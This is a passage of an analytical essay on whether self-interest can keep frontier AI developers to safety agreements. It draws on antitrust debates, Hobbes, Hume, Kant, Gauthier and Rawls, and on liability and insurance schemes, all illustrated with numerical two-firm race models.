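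Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. In April, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division told Semafor that he was open to "creative solutions" but that his staff were watching how AI companies collaborate (*DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, though he was giving his personal opinion (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). Stanley Woodward, who by then headed the antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work and offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. Mondaq adds that two prominent Biden administration officials, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, also saw no need for an exemption,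 so the scepticism isn't confined to one party.

The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance. It can also tell a company, in a business review letter, whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing options like these leave more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests.

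Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to letting the agencies weigh lost competition against added safety at all, because they have no expertise in doing so and the engineers' case arguably forbids it. The Chamber printed the replies without names or a count, so they show the range of opinion better than how common each view was.

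A guidance letter from the Justice Department sets out what the department will do, but it does not stop a subscriber from suing. Only Congress can fully protect developers from cases like *Buist*. It could do so by creating a safe harbour, a legal description of conduct for which companies would not be liable. In 2025, Felstead proposed safe harbours for cooperation between frontier developers. A narrow one could cover shared test results, incident reports and minimum tests open to any developer, while leaving each company to choose its own prices and release dates. That would protect most safety cooperation, but not an agreement on pace.

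Congress could also set the pace of AI development itself. Companies that slow down because a law requires it have not made an agreement with each other, and the *Buist* plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking for such a law. This avoids the cartel problem but not the danger of capture, since the leading developers would lobby over the law's terms.

### What the motive proves

Many critics go further and say that the companies invented or exaggerated the danger. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that people with nothing to gain are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Researchers who worry about AI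 may also be more willing to answer such a survey. Several people have left AI companies to warn about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, refused to sign a non-disparagement clause when he quit OpenAI, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

Alexander also shows that some of the executives held these views before they had companies to protect. Amodei took part in a long debate about the risks of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said in a podcast interview that he hoped AI organisations could cooperate on safety. An adviser he had hired then proposed a coalition of AI developers to OpenAI's executives. By the adviser's account, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, couldn't see how a coalition would help OpenAI beat its competitors and kept asking how the company could raise more money. Amodei evidently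 didn't come up with the idea of a coalition in 2026 to protect Anthropic's lead, and at least one executive who cared about winning saw no advantage in it.

Townhall partly answers the first point by noting that two of Anthropic's investors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, also fund AI safety groups, so some apparently independent voices have financial links to the company. But those links can hardly explain the opinions of more than a thousand researchers, most of them at universities.

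Alexander's evidence convincingly rebuts the claim that the fear of extinction is a marketing trick. It is much weaker against the cartel objection, which doesn't depend on insincerity. An executive can fear extinction and still prefer the safety rule that suits his company. Similarly, a court applying the rule of reason looks at an agreement's effects on competition, and the plaintiff does not have to show that the safety reasons are false.

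Common rules that firms want for selfish reasons can still make everyone else safer, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. The motive matters more when several rules would provide the same safety. Suppose that a government could fund equally good inspections with either a flat fee of 5 per company or a charge of 5% of revenue. A leader with revenue of 400 would pay 5 under the flat fee and 20 under the percentage charge. A rival with revenue of 20 would pay 5 under the flat fee, a quarter of its revenue, and 1 under the percentage charge. The leader could sincerely support inspections and still lobby for the flat fee, which might ruin its rival. Legislators who accept the leader's warning about the danger therefore have good reason to get advice on the details from someone else.

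## The view that self-interest cannot secure compliance without a sense of justice

Suppose that the leading developers agree on fair limits and regular inspections, and that each of them gains from the agreement. One day, one of them may still find that breaking it would pay better. Critics of self-interest argue that a purely self-interested developer will then break it, in four steps:

1. A purely self-interested party keeps a bargain only while keeping it pays.
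2. Some breaches stay secret, and others make the winner too powerful to punish, so later penalties cannot deter them.
3. An enforcer who is also purely self-interested enforces the bargain only while enforcing it pays.
4. Lasting restraint therefore requires someone who keeps fair terms because they are fair.

The problem is much older than AI. Thomas Hobbes wrote about a man who breaks his word to win supreme power, and David Hume about one who cheats when nobody will notice.

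### A breach too big to punish

In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, the fifteenth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argues with a character he calls the Foole. The Foole admits that people make promises and that breaking them may count as unjust. But he asks why a reasonable person should keep a promise when breaking it would serve him better, especially if he would gain enough that he no longer had to fear other people's anger or power. The examples are about seizing a throne. In myth, Jupiter overthrew his father, Saturn. In English law, according to the jurist Edward Coke, an heir condemned for treason could still inherit the crown, and doing so cancelled his conviction.

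Hobbes replies that an action likely to ruin you is unreasonable, even if luck saves you. He adds that nobody can survive without allies. A man who thinks he may cheat his allies can stay among them only if they misjudge him, and he cannot count on that. A rebel cannot reasonably expect to win the throne, and if he does, he teaches others to overthrow him.

AI developers also have confederates, including chip makers, power companies, staff, customers and governments, and any of these might abandon a developer that broke its agreements. This is a good selfish reason to keep most agreements. However, Hobbes assumes that the cheat will probably fail and will still need other people, and a decisive lead could make both assumptions false. A developer whose AI could do its research, run its business and defend its computers would need far fewer allies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any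 developer could get that far ahead, which supports Hobbes's argument, but a developer might still break an agreement because it wrongly believed it could gain such a lead.

In the two-firm example, the prospect of a decisive lead would greatly increase the gain from breaking a joint pause. Originally, a firm with no stake of its own got 81 by breaking the pause and 49 by keeping it. Suppose a firm near the end of the race could instead win a prize of 1,000 and leave its rival with nothing, at the same 10% risk of catastrophe. Breaking the pause would then bring it 900. It would keep the bargain only if its own stake exceeded about 10,600, compared with 400 before.

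The stake needed depends heavily on how dangerous the final sprint is. If it carried a 50% risk of catastrophe instead of 10%, a stake of about 940 would be enough.

Fines have a similar problem. Hobbes thought promises bind only where some power can punish a breach by more than the breaker expects to gain. In this example, the fine would have to exceed 851, and a court would have to be able to collect it from the winner.

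### A breach that nobody notices

In the conclusion of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume describes a "sensible knave" who knows that society could not survive if nobody respected property. The knave therefore generally follows the rules, but breaks them whenever a dishonest act would bring him a large profit and do society no noticeable harm.

A developer could reason the same way about one skipped test, or one training run slightly above an agreed limit. The breach might save it a month and hardly change the total risk. But its rivals could all make the same exception, and the agreement would then protect nobody.

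Hume admits that it would be difficult to find an answer that satisfied the knave, but he offers three replies. Honest people value their integrity and peace of mind above any profit. Knaves who mean to cheat only in moderation eventually give in to a bigger temptation, get caught and lose everyone's trust. And even a knave who is never caught has given up his good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws". *Hume's Ethics* (2023) calls it debatable whether Hume's answer is fully satisfactory.

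The warning about temptation gives even a selfish person a reason to be honest, since he may be worse at cheating than he thinks. The appeals to integrity and character work only on someone who already cares about being honest, so they support the critics. They are also harder to apply to a company, because only its directors and employees have peace of mind to lose. Hobbes also describes a just man who would scorn to owe his comfort to fraud or a broken promise, but he thought such people were rare.

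### Small sacrifices and large ones

In *Democracy in America*, Tocqueville is more optimistic about what self-interest can achieve. He reports that Americans of the 1830s rarely praised virtue for its beauty. They argued that it was useful, and willingly gave up some of their time and property for the common good because they expected to benefit too. Tocqueville calls this "interest rightly understood", which closely resembles reframed self-interest. He thought it suited his age better than any other moral theory. He writes that Americans sacrifice some of their private interests to save the rest, while Europeans try to keep everything and often lose it all.

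He also describes its limits. Interest rightly understood produces small daily acts of self-denial, but no great sacrifices. He says it would be far from enough if people considered only this life, because many sacrifices go unrewarded during it. He thought religion made up for this by promising a reward in the next life.

Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, which is a small sacrifice of this kind. Giving up a decisive lead would be a great sacrifice, and on Tocqueville's account a developer would need a motive other than self-interest to make it.

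Small sacrifices may help create that motive. Tocqueville argues that interest rightly understood gradually draws people towards virtue by giving them good habits. If a company had admitted inspectors for years, its staff might not even consider breaking an agreement. But fast-growing companies replace much of their staff and management, and they could lose these habits when those people leave.

### The last move

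Repeated dealings give selfish parties a reason to keep their word, but this reason disappears when the dealings are about to end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates the problem with two farmers imagined by Hume. One farmer's corn is ripe today and the other's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain if they helped each other, but the farmer who receives help today has no selfish reason to return it tomorrow. His neighbour knows this and refuses to help, so both lose their harvests. Two developers that agreed to pause in turn would face the same problem, because the second could benefit from the first one's pause and then refuse to pause.

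If the farmers expect many more harvests, each has a reason to help now so that he receives help later. Suppose the two-firm race also takes place in rounds, and a firm with no stake of its own expects its rival to race forever after a breach. The firm gains 32 by cheating and then loses 6 in every later round, so it keeps the agreement only if the chance of another round is at least 84%.

If firms know when the race will end, this cooperation can fail from the beginning. In the earlier example of a joint pledge, a firm with no stake of its own gained from cheating only if the breach stayed hidden for more than about 16% of the race. If inspectors take four weeks to discover a breach, such a firm gains from cheating once less than about 25 weeks remain.

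Both firms can work this out, so each expects the other to cheat from that point on. The agreement will then end about 25 weeks early whatever they do, so they also have little to lose by cheating in the 25 weeks before that. They repeat this reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, until they conclude that they should cheat on the first day.

People rarely take backward induction that far. In one game, two players take turns removing one or two dollar bills from a pile, and the game ends as soon as someone takes two. By backward induction, the first player should take two immediately and leave the rest, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people rarely play this way. In long prisoner's dilemmas with a fixed number of rounds, except in the last few rounds, people also behave much as they do when the length is uncertain. Even a selfish player can have reason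 to cooperate until near the end if the other player might be a habitual cooperator.

These findings give some hope for the early part of an AI race, but less for the end, when people tend to cheat and one breach might decide the outcome. Developers don't know when someone will gain a decisive lead, and this uncertainty helps sustain cooperation. But if each can tell roughly when further dealings will become too unlikely to matter, that is enough for them to start cheating.

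### A constitution for devils

An enforcer appointed to prevent cheating also has interests. Hobbes presumed that everyone acts for his own benefit, and concluded that nobody should judge a dispute if he would profit from one side's victory. Such a judge, he wrote, has taken "though an unavoidable bribe, yet a bribe". This would rule out as a judge any government that wants its own country's developers to win. An evaluator that depends on fees from the company it inspects has a similar conflict of interest.

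Kant's *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace* (1795) gives the best-known reply. Some of Kant's contemporaries thought that only angels could live under a republican constitution, since ordinary people were too selfish. Kant answered that even a "race of devils" (often translated as a "nation of devils") could organise a state, as long as they were intelligent. Each devil wants general laws for his own protection but secretly wants to exempt himself. A good constitution sets their selfish aims against each other so that they behave in public as if they had none, which allows a person to be a good citizen without being morally good.

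Kant also thought that a good constitution produces good morals, and that people should not wait for good morals to produce one. The critics expect the reverse order, with justice arising before institutions.

Such a constitution might work even if its inspectors are selfish and don't care about justice. Suppose that a developer would gain 851 from a breach, and that every inspector who helps to prove it earns a reward of 100. If there is only one inspector, the developer can buy the inspector's silence for slightly more than 100 and still profit. If there are nine, each with separate access to the evidence, the developer has to pay more than 900 to silence them all, which is more than it would gain from the breach.

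Bribery is even harder for a developer that plans to put itself beyond punishment. Its accomplices know that it can ignore its debts once it has won, so it has to pay them in advance rather than out of its winnings.

This reply has two weaknesses if one developer could gain a decisive lead. Kant's devils need the law to preserve themselves, but a developer that expects to dominate its rivals may think it doesn't need the law. The reply also requires the state to stay more powerful than any of the devils, because otherwise nobody can guarantee the inspectors' access or pay their rewards.

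Rivalry between countries makes the problem harder. Kant opposed a single power ruling all states because he expected it to become a despotism and then collapse into anarchy. He relied instead on a balance between rival states and their shared interest in trade, but conceded that these did not give enough certainty to predict the future. His reply is therefore convincing for companies under a strong government, but much less so for a race between the United States and China.

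### When a cooperative disposition pays

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to answer the Foole differently. He argued that a selfish person has good reason to become someone who keeps fair agreements. Esmaeili's *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained* (2021) goes through the argument, quoting Gauthier at length.

Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always chooses what is best for himself, given what he expects others to do. A constrained maximiser does her part in a fair joint plan if she expects the others to do theirs. When she thinks she is dealing with straightforward maximisers, she behaves as they do, so they can exploit her only if she misjudges them.

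If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximisers would do better, because they could cooperate with each other and nobody would trust the straightforward maximisers. Real people are what Gauthier calls translucent, meaning that others can judge their disposition better than by guessing, but not with certainty.

For this case, Gauthier sets the payoff for exploiting someone at 1 and the victim's payoff at 0. Mutual cooperation brings each person u″, and non-cooperation brings a smaller payoff, u′. A share r of the population consists of constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, there is a probability q that the straightforward maximiser recognises her disposition, goes unrecognised himself, and exploits her.

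A constrained maximiser can then expect

u′ + r × p × (u″ − u′) − (1 − r) × q × u′,

and a straightforward maximiser can expect

u′ + r × q × (1 − u′).

The constrained maximiser does better if

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r) × u′/(r × (u″ − u′)).

The first fraction on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second adds the losses a constrained maximiser suffers when exploited, which matter more when cooperators are rare.

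For example, if u′ is 1/3, u″ is 2/3 and half the population are constrained maximisers, the right-hand side is 2 + 1 = 3, so cooperators must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to fall victim to an exploiter they meet. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.2, both dispositions yield 0.40. If p rises to 0.8, the constrained maximiser gets 0.43 and the straightforward maximiser still gets 0.40.

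The required ratio falls to about 2.1 if 90% of people are constrained maximisers and rises to 11 if only 10% are. Gauthier concludes that people should learn to judge each other's sincerity, because those who cannot do so lose the benefits of cooperation.

Gauthier agrees with the critics that lasting cooperation requires people who do not recalculate their interest at every opportunity to cheat. Unlike the critics, he thinks people can have a self-interested reason to become like this. They would then behave much like people with a sense of justice.

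It is hard to explain why the disposition to cooperate would survive a real temptation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why others, even if they can see that someone sincerely intends to cooperate, should expect her to do so when she would benefit from ignoring that intention. Computer programs avoid this problem if their designers fix the rule in advance, so adopting such a disposition is more convincing as advice on designing agents than as advice to people who can change their minds.

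Franssen (1994) raises another objection in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, arguing that Gauthier's calculation may work only for one rational person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If the others are also choosing their dispositions, that person cannot take the share of cooperators, r, as given. If each of a few competing developers expects the others to remain straightforward maximizers, r is close to zero and the formula requires an enormous ratio, so none of them has a reason to change first. The choice of disposition then becomes an assurance game itself.

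### Inspection close to a decisive lead

Gauthier's condition gives a way to estimate how good inspections would have to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that firms may be easier to judge than people because they may have to deliberate publicly before they act. Embedded evaluators could make firms even easier to judge.

When half of all developers are sincere cooperators, the required ratio is the difference between the best and worst payoffs, divided by each firm's gain when both hold rather than race. In the original two-firm example, the ratio for firms with no stake of their own is (81 − 9)/(49 − 43) = 12.

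Suppose that inspectors clear 90% of sincere developers and 10% of insincere ones, and that a joint pause takes effect only if they clear both firms. Two sincere developers then cooperate 81% of the time, and an insincere developer exploits a sincere one 9% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities, p/q, is 9, which is too low for firms that need at least 12.

A developer's plan to cheat can also be discovered after the inspection. Capraro and Halpern (2016) attribute some cooperation to people's fear that others will notice their decision to cheat, as poker players notice a nervous opponent. A developer might likewise comply because it expects its rival to notice the preparations for a breach and start racing before the breach produces an advantage.

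The table gives the requirements for an ordinary breach and for one that brings the decisive prize of 1,000, assuming that half of developers are sincere and that inspectors clear 90% of the sincere ones.

| Type of breach and each firm's own stake | Required p/q | Insincere developers that inspectors can wrongly clear, at most | Required chance that the rival notices in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, stake of 0 | 12 | 7.5% | 84% |
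| Ordinary, stake of 300 | 1.7 | 52% | 16% |
| Decisive, stake of 0 | 150 | 0.6% | 99.3% |
| Decisive, stake of 300 | 21 | 4.2% | 95% |

Inspection and a developer's own stake work well together against an ordinary breach. In the original example, a stake of 300 was too small to prevent a race, but with that stake even mediocre inspection is good enough. If the breach would be decisive, inspectors have to be right almost every time.

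More inspections could help. If a developer had to pass two independent inspections with the same error rates, the ratio would rise from 9 to 81, and with three, to 729. These ratios would meet most or all of the table's requirements. But a developer that had learned to deceive one team of inspectors would probably deceive others who examined the same records and asked the same questions.

Inspections cannot reveal a decision that a company has not yet made. Inspectors can check how much computing power a developer is using and whether it follows its own rules, but not what its board will do when a decisive lead comes within reach, which the board itself may not know. A sincere developer could pass every inspection for years and then change its mind.

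Developers could reduce this risk by making it harder to act on a change of mind. For instance, they could give an outside body control over part of their computing power, so that none could start a very large training run without its permission. This would work like the fixed rule in a computer program, although the outside body would need the protections that Kant's constitution was meant to provide.

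Employees can also stop a breach, and a sense of justice may matter most among them. Someone who keeps fair terms because they are fair can help stop a breach without running the company. Suppose 100 people have to know about a breach, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it in time. The chance that at least one does is 99.4%, which meets even the strictest requirement in the table. With 50 people it is 92%, and with 10 it is only 40%.

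These odds are probably too optimistic, because colleagues influence each other and a company can choose whom to tell. They also depend on how many people the work requires. As AI takes over more of a developer's research, fewer employees have to know about a breach, and a selfish leader depends less on the consent of people who might refuse. Limiting how much of that research AI can do would therefore also preserve some of the human checks on a developer close to a decisive lead.

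## The view that fair terms must come before the bargain

Suppose two developers agree to hold off, admit inspectors and never cheat. Their agreement may still be unjust, because the people who would bear most of the losses had no say in it. A party that understands its own interest can judge whether a deal is good for it, but this doesn't settle who should take part or what each side may bring to the negotiation. Some philosophers conclude that people have to answer these questions fairly before they bargain.

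The argument comes from political philosophy, though critics of AI developers have made parts of it. An article in the online magazine Savage Minds objects to Amodei's plan for democracies to agree on safety standards and limits among themselves. It calls for every country to contribute, whatever its ideology, because it says AI development has been elitist in democracies and dictatorships alike. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) thinks that Amodei and his peers are sincerely worried, but that their worry is mixed with self-interest and elitism. He argues that people explain their own motives in ways that suit their self-image. If he is right, even well-meaning executives are poor judges of what is fair to others, which is a reason to let others speak for themselves.

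### What the outsiders lose

The two-firm example has so far left out the public. Suppose a catastrophe would cost outsiders 100,000 in total, in the same units as the firms' profits. When both firms have a stake of 600 and hold, each expects 37. The remaining 2% risk of catastrophe gives outsiders an expected loss of 2,000.

Suppose a safety measure would remove this remaining risk. Each firm would then get 50 instead of 37, so the measure is worth 13 to each. Together the two firms would pay at most 26 for it, although it is worth 2,026 to everyone combined. If it costs 30, they will not buy it, even if they are honest and well-informed and cooperate perfectly.

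A greater fear of catastrophe would not help much. Even if each firm's own stake were 10,000, the two would pay at most 402 for a measure worth 2,402. Saeri and colleagues call this kind of gap between exposure and control a form of moral hazard.

The firms' bargain partly protects outsiders. If both firms raced, the risk would be 14% and the outsiders' expected loss would be 14,000. By holding, the firms reduce that loss by 12,000, even if they never think about outsiders, so the objection is about the remaining 2,000.

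Outsiders may also gain from AI. If its success were worth more than about 2,040 to them, they would have reason to accept a 2% risk. Many might do so gladly, but the two firms strike their bargain without asking them.

### Rawls on truces and fair terms

Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, compares a modus vivendi to a treaty that two rival states keep only while it suits them both. His test is whether the parties would still support the agreement if one of them became dominant. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants would have failed this test because both believed that a ruler had a duty to suppress heresy, so either side would have ended religious toleration once it was strong enough.

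Rawls hoped for what he called an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. In the expanded edition of *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) calls the result "stability for the right reasons". He imagines a country where several faiths are about equally strong and the constitution fully protects religious liberty. If each faith would impose itself given the chance, the country is stable only for the wrong reasons. The same is true if citizens support the constitution only until their own beliefs start to lose ground. A developer that supports common limits only until it loses customers because of them would be much like these citizens.

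Whether such a developer would keep its word is a separate question from whether the terms are fair. Rawls addresses fairness by distinguishing rational people, who pursue their own ends effectively, from reasonable people, who also offer others fair terms and keep to them even when doing so is somewhat against their interests, provided the others do too.

Fair terms must meet what Rawls calls the criterion of reciprocity. The people who propose the terms must think it at least reasonable for others, as free and equal citizens, to accept them, and not because they are dominated, manipulated or in a weaker position. Outsiders might reasonably accept a 2% risk if they shared in the benefits, had reliable information and could change the terms later. The terms don't meet the criterion if outsiders tolerate the risk only because they cannot stop it.

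Rawls also wanted political arguments that the public can check. He warned that speculative and complicated calculations make people with conflicting interests suspicious of each other, even when the person making them is sincere. A developer's private estimate that its next model carries a 2% risk of catastrophe is such a calculation. Independent evaluators who publish their findings would make the estimate easier to check, but the public would still need a say in how much risk is too much.

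None of this requires companies to give up their interests. Rawls accepts that groups can often agree within just institutions simply because their interests coincide, but the institutions themselves need moral support. He worked out his principles for the basic institutions of a constitutional democracy and left their extension to private associations and relations between states for later. His theory is therefore more useful for deciding who should write the rules for AI developers than for deciding how a developer should behave.

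It is also less useful for protecting people in other countries. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so if the losses were spread evenly, about 96,000 of the outsiders' 100,000 would fall on people no American legislator represents.

### Where the bargaining starts

Gauthier, who tried to derive morality from self-interest, also limits what the parties may bring to the bargain. Torek (1994), in *Liberties, Not Rights*, explains why with an example from the economist James Buchanan. Two people live in a world with one scarce good, which falls from the sky on each of them in fixed amounts. Each puts effort into stealing from the other and guarding against theft. Eventually they reach a balance, and both would gain if they agreed to stop.

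Buchanan treats this balance as the starting point for their agreement, so the better thief receives part of the other's goods in return for peace. Gauthier objects that the victim would be irrational to keep such an agreement. The threat to resume fighting is not credible, because nobody would gain from carrying it out. Handing over goods would also reward past thefts and encourage others to start stealing before they negotiate.

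The starting point matters just as much in the AI example. If the parties start from the race, the two firms can ask the outsiders for up to 12,000 in return for holding, perhaps as subsidies or legal privileges. Other companies would then have a reason to start racing in order to be paid to stop. If outsiders instead start with a right not to be endangered, the firms would have to pay them 2,000 for permission to impose even the 2% risk. The firms expect to earn only 98 between them, so they could not afford it. Each side can calculate its best bargain from either starting point, but the calculation doesn't show which starting point is right.

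Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) rules out starting points for a bargain that depend on taking advantage of others. Under his "proviso", people may not better their situation through dealings that worsen someone else's. He adapted it from John Locke's condition that anyone who takes unowned land must leave "enough, and as good" for others. Gauthier argues that without the proviso, cooperation tends to be unstable, because it depends on ideology, entrenched history or one side's better technology. The last of these is a concern for a bargain between AI developers and the public, because the developers have the better technology.

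But the proviso gives bystanders limited protection, because Gauthier judges whether people are better or worse off by comparing their situation with what it would be if the other party were absent. *Providing for Rights* (Hubin and Lambeth 1988) discusses his example of a fisherman who dumps waste in a river and kills many of the fish downstream. The fisherman doesn't violate the proviso, since he would be no worse off if nobody lived downstream. A developer that endangers strangers could make the same defence, because it doesn't profit from the strangers being there.

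Torek's account limits this defence to people who have no other dealings with each other. Developers have such dealings with most people, because they sell to the public, train their models on what people have written, and depend on public courts and power grids.

Hubin and Lambeth give a harder case, in which a cruel slave owner's only rival is even crueller and would own all the slaves if the first owner were gone. By Gauthier's measure the first owner doesn't worsen the slaves' situation, so the proviso permits what he does. They regard this as a defect in the proviso. AI developers offer a similar defence when they argue that if they stopped, a less careful company would take their place.

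In the two-firm example, this defence leaves part of the harm unaccounted for. If both firms race, each can point out that its rival alone would have created a 10% risk, and that its own participation adds only four percentage points, or 4,000 in harm to the outsiders. The two firms together then accept responsibility for 8,000 of the 14,000, and neither accepts responsibility for the remaining 6,000.

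The proviso also makes an exception for people who can avoid harming others only by making themselves worse off. Torek reads Gauthier as requiring them to keep the harm as small as possible. Hubin and Lambeth still find the exception too generous, because it lets someone do enormous harm to avoid a slight loss, and suggest requiring proportionality. Without that requirement, a firm might justify imposing a loss of 2,000 on outsiders to avoid losing 50 itself. Gauthier's theory supports the claim that fairness comes before bargaining, but it would need a stronger proviso to protect people from AI risks.

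### The rules of the game

The best-known defence of self-interested companies also depends on rules being in place first. In *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970), the economist Milton Friedman argued that a business should pursue profit as long as it stays within "the rules of the game", meaning open and free competition without deception or fraud. He also expected executives to obey the law and respect ethical custom. Elsewhere, he accepted that governments may have to step in when people harm others who have no practical way to charge them for it.

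The philosopher Joseph Heath sets a stricter standard in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014). In his view, society allows companies to pursue profit because competition usually turns profit-seeking to everyone's benefit. Competition fails to do this when a company can push its costs onto others, or when customers cannot judge what they are buying. Heath argues that companies should not profit from such market failures, even when the law lets them, and should not oppose regulation that would correct the failures.

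Suppose a developer can save 5 by skipping a test that no law requires, and that skipping it raises the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If the developer's stake is 600, its own expected loss rises by only 0.65, but the outsiders' rises by 100. Under Friedman's rule, the developer may skip the test unless custom demands it, as long as it doesn't deceive anyone about having done so. Under Heath's rule, it may not, because the saving comes at the outsiders' expense.

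When the law makes companies pay for the harm they cause, the two rules recommend much the same conduct. Their recommendations differ when the law is out of date, which is common with a technology that changes as fast as AI. Heath's rule then protects the public better, but a developer that follows it gives up 5 that a less scrupulous competitor keeps.

### Making firms pay for the harm

The most direct legal remedy is liability. If a court could make the two firms pay for the outsiders' whole loss, they would buy any safety measure that cost less than 2,026. Regulators would not need to know which measure was best, because the firms would have a strong incentive to find out.

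In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell explains the main difficulty with liability. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so any harm beyond that costs it nothing, and it takes too little care. If each firm in the example could pay damages of 500 after a catastrophe, its stake would rise from 600 to 1,100. That is above the threshold of 850, so each firm would hold regardless of what the other did. But removing the last 2% of risk would be worth only 23 to each firm, or 46 to the two together. Liability would therefore end the race, but the firms would still be unwilling to pay for most measures that would make the public safer.

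This assumes the firms still have 500 to pay. If the catastrophe destroyed their assets anyway, liability would add nothing to their stake. If it killed everyone or brought down the government, there would be no court in which to sue.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award extra damages after smaller accidents, to reflect the much worse ones that might have happened. If there were 200 small accidents for every catastrophe, extra damages of 500 for each would add up to the full 100,000. If there were only 20, each award would have to be 5,000, far more than the firms could pay. The scheme would not cover a catastrophe that came without any smaller accidents.

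A government could also require developers to insure against the harm, so that they pay before it happens. At a 2% risk, a fair premium for the outsiders' losses would be 2,000, about twenty times what the two firms expect to earn. The firms would have to cut the risk to about 0.1% to afford the premium. Some projects that the public would welcome might never go ahead, because the firms would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit.

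Real insurers could not cover losses on this scale. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million or more when they weigh safety rules, so a million deaths would come to roughly $10 trillion or more.

The United States faced a smaller version of this problem with nuclear power, and Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Operators must now buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, whoever caused the accident. This mutual insurance gives each operator a financial interest in the safety of the others. The scheme provides roughly $16 billion in total.

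The operators owe nothing beyond that sum, and Congress decides what to do about any remaining damage. In 2016, the Japanese government estimated that the Fukushima disaster would cost about $190 billion, nearly twelve times as much as the American scheme could pay. The cap therefore leaves the public with the worst risks, and critics call it a subsidy. But Congress set the cap, and voters can replace its members. The outsiders in the two-firm example have no such control over the firms' agreement.

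A similar scheme for AI would have fewer contributors, since there are over 90 American reactors but only a handful of frontier developers. A large enough catastrophe could also ruin all of them at once. Insurance could make developers take into account accidents that cost billions of dollars. For anything much larger, a government would have to act before the harm occurred, for instance by refusing to license a model until its developer had reduced the risk. The government would need its own way of judging the danger, because neither a court nor an insurer could price it reliably.

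### Whether a truce should come first

People have disagreed about justice for thousands of years and may not agree on fair terms before the botnet that Amodei fears, which could arrive within a year. Even modest laws can take more than a year to pass. On 16 September 2026, according to Savage Minds, Senator John Kennedy failed to get unanimous consent for a requirement that AI companies have an emergency shut-off. If the two firms in the example raced while everyone else debated fair terms, the outsiders' expected loss would be 14,000, compared with 2,000 under an unfair truce.

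This is a strong reply to anyone who would delay a truce until people agree about justice, but a much weaker one to someone who wants the public to have a say in the truce from the beginning. The firms could publish their terms, admit public representatives and let the agreement expire unless a legislature renewed it, and none of this would need to take long.

Rawls himself thought that people could come to value an arrangement they had first accepted only as a truce. After the Reformation, people reluctantly accepted toleration because the alternative was endless civil war. He argued that most people's religious and moral beliefs are loose enough that they can come to value such an arrangement without first working out whether it fits everything else they believe. If they later notice a conflict, they may revise their beliefs instead of giving up the arrangement. Trust also grows as cooperation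 succeeds, and Rawls suggested that it is hard "to believe in the damnation of those with whom we have long cooperated".

But Rawls expected this change to take generations. He also assumed that the institutions were fair from the start, so only people's reasons for supporting them had to change. In a pact that left out the public, the terms would have to change too, and the developers that benefited from the original terms would have reason to resist.

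Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, doubts that a truce has to grow into a moral consensus. She uses formal models of democracy to argue that self-interested citizens can restrain themselves, compromise and give priority to the political system, so that their agreement can survive large shifts in power. In such models, a party that loses an election accepts the result because it may win the next one and because other citizens would resist a coup.

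Basu gives good reason to think that Rawls underestimated self-interest. But the citizens in these models can vote and punish a party that breaks the rules. People outside a pact between developers have much less power over its members, so the members' self-interest protects those outsiders less.

The British philosopher John Gray is probably the best-known defender of modus vivendi. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), he argues that people can live well in many incompatible ways, so politics should aim for peaceful coexistence instead of agreement on one conception of justice. According to Ferrara's *How to accommodate modus vivendi within normative political theory*, Gray and Rawls agree that any worthwhile life requires certain basic goods. Rawls believed these goods were compatible, whereas Gray thinks they often conflict. For example, slower AI development might save some people from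 a catastrophe but deny others a cure.

Ferrara replies that Gray misreads Rawls, who offered the overlapping consensus as an ideal to work towards or a standard for judging real societies. Gray's work also gives doubtful support to the view that developers' self-interest is enough. Basu points out that Gray and other defenders of modus vivendi base it on culture, norms and personal values as well as interest.

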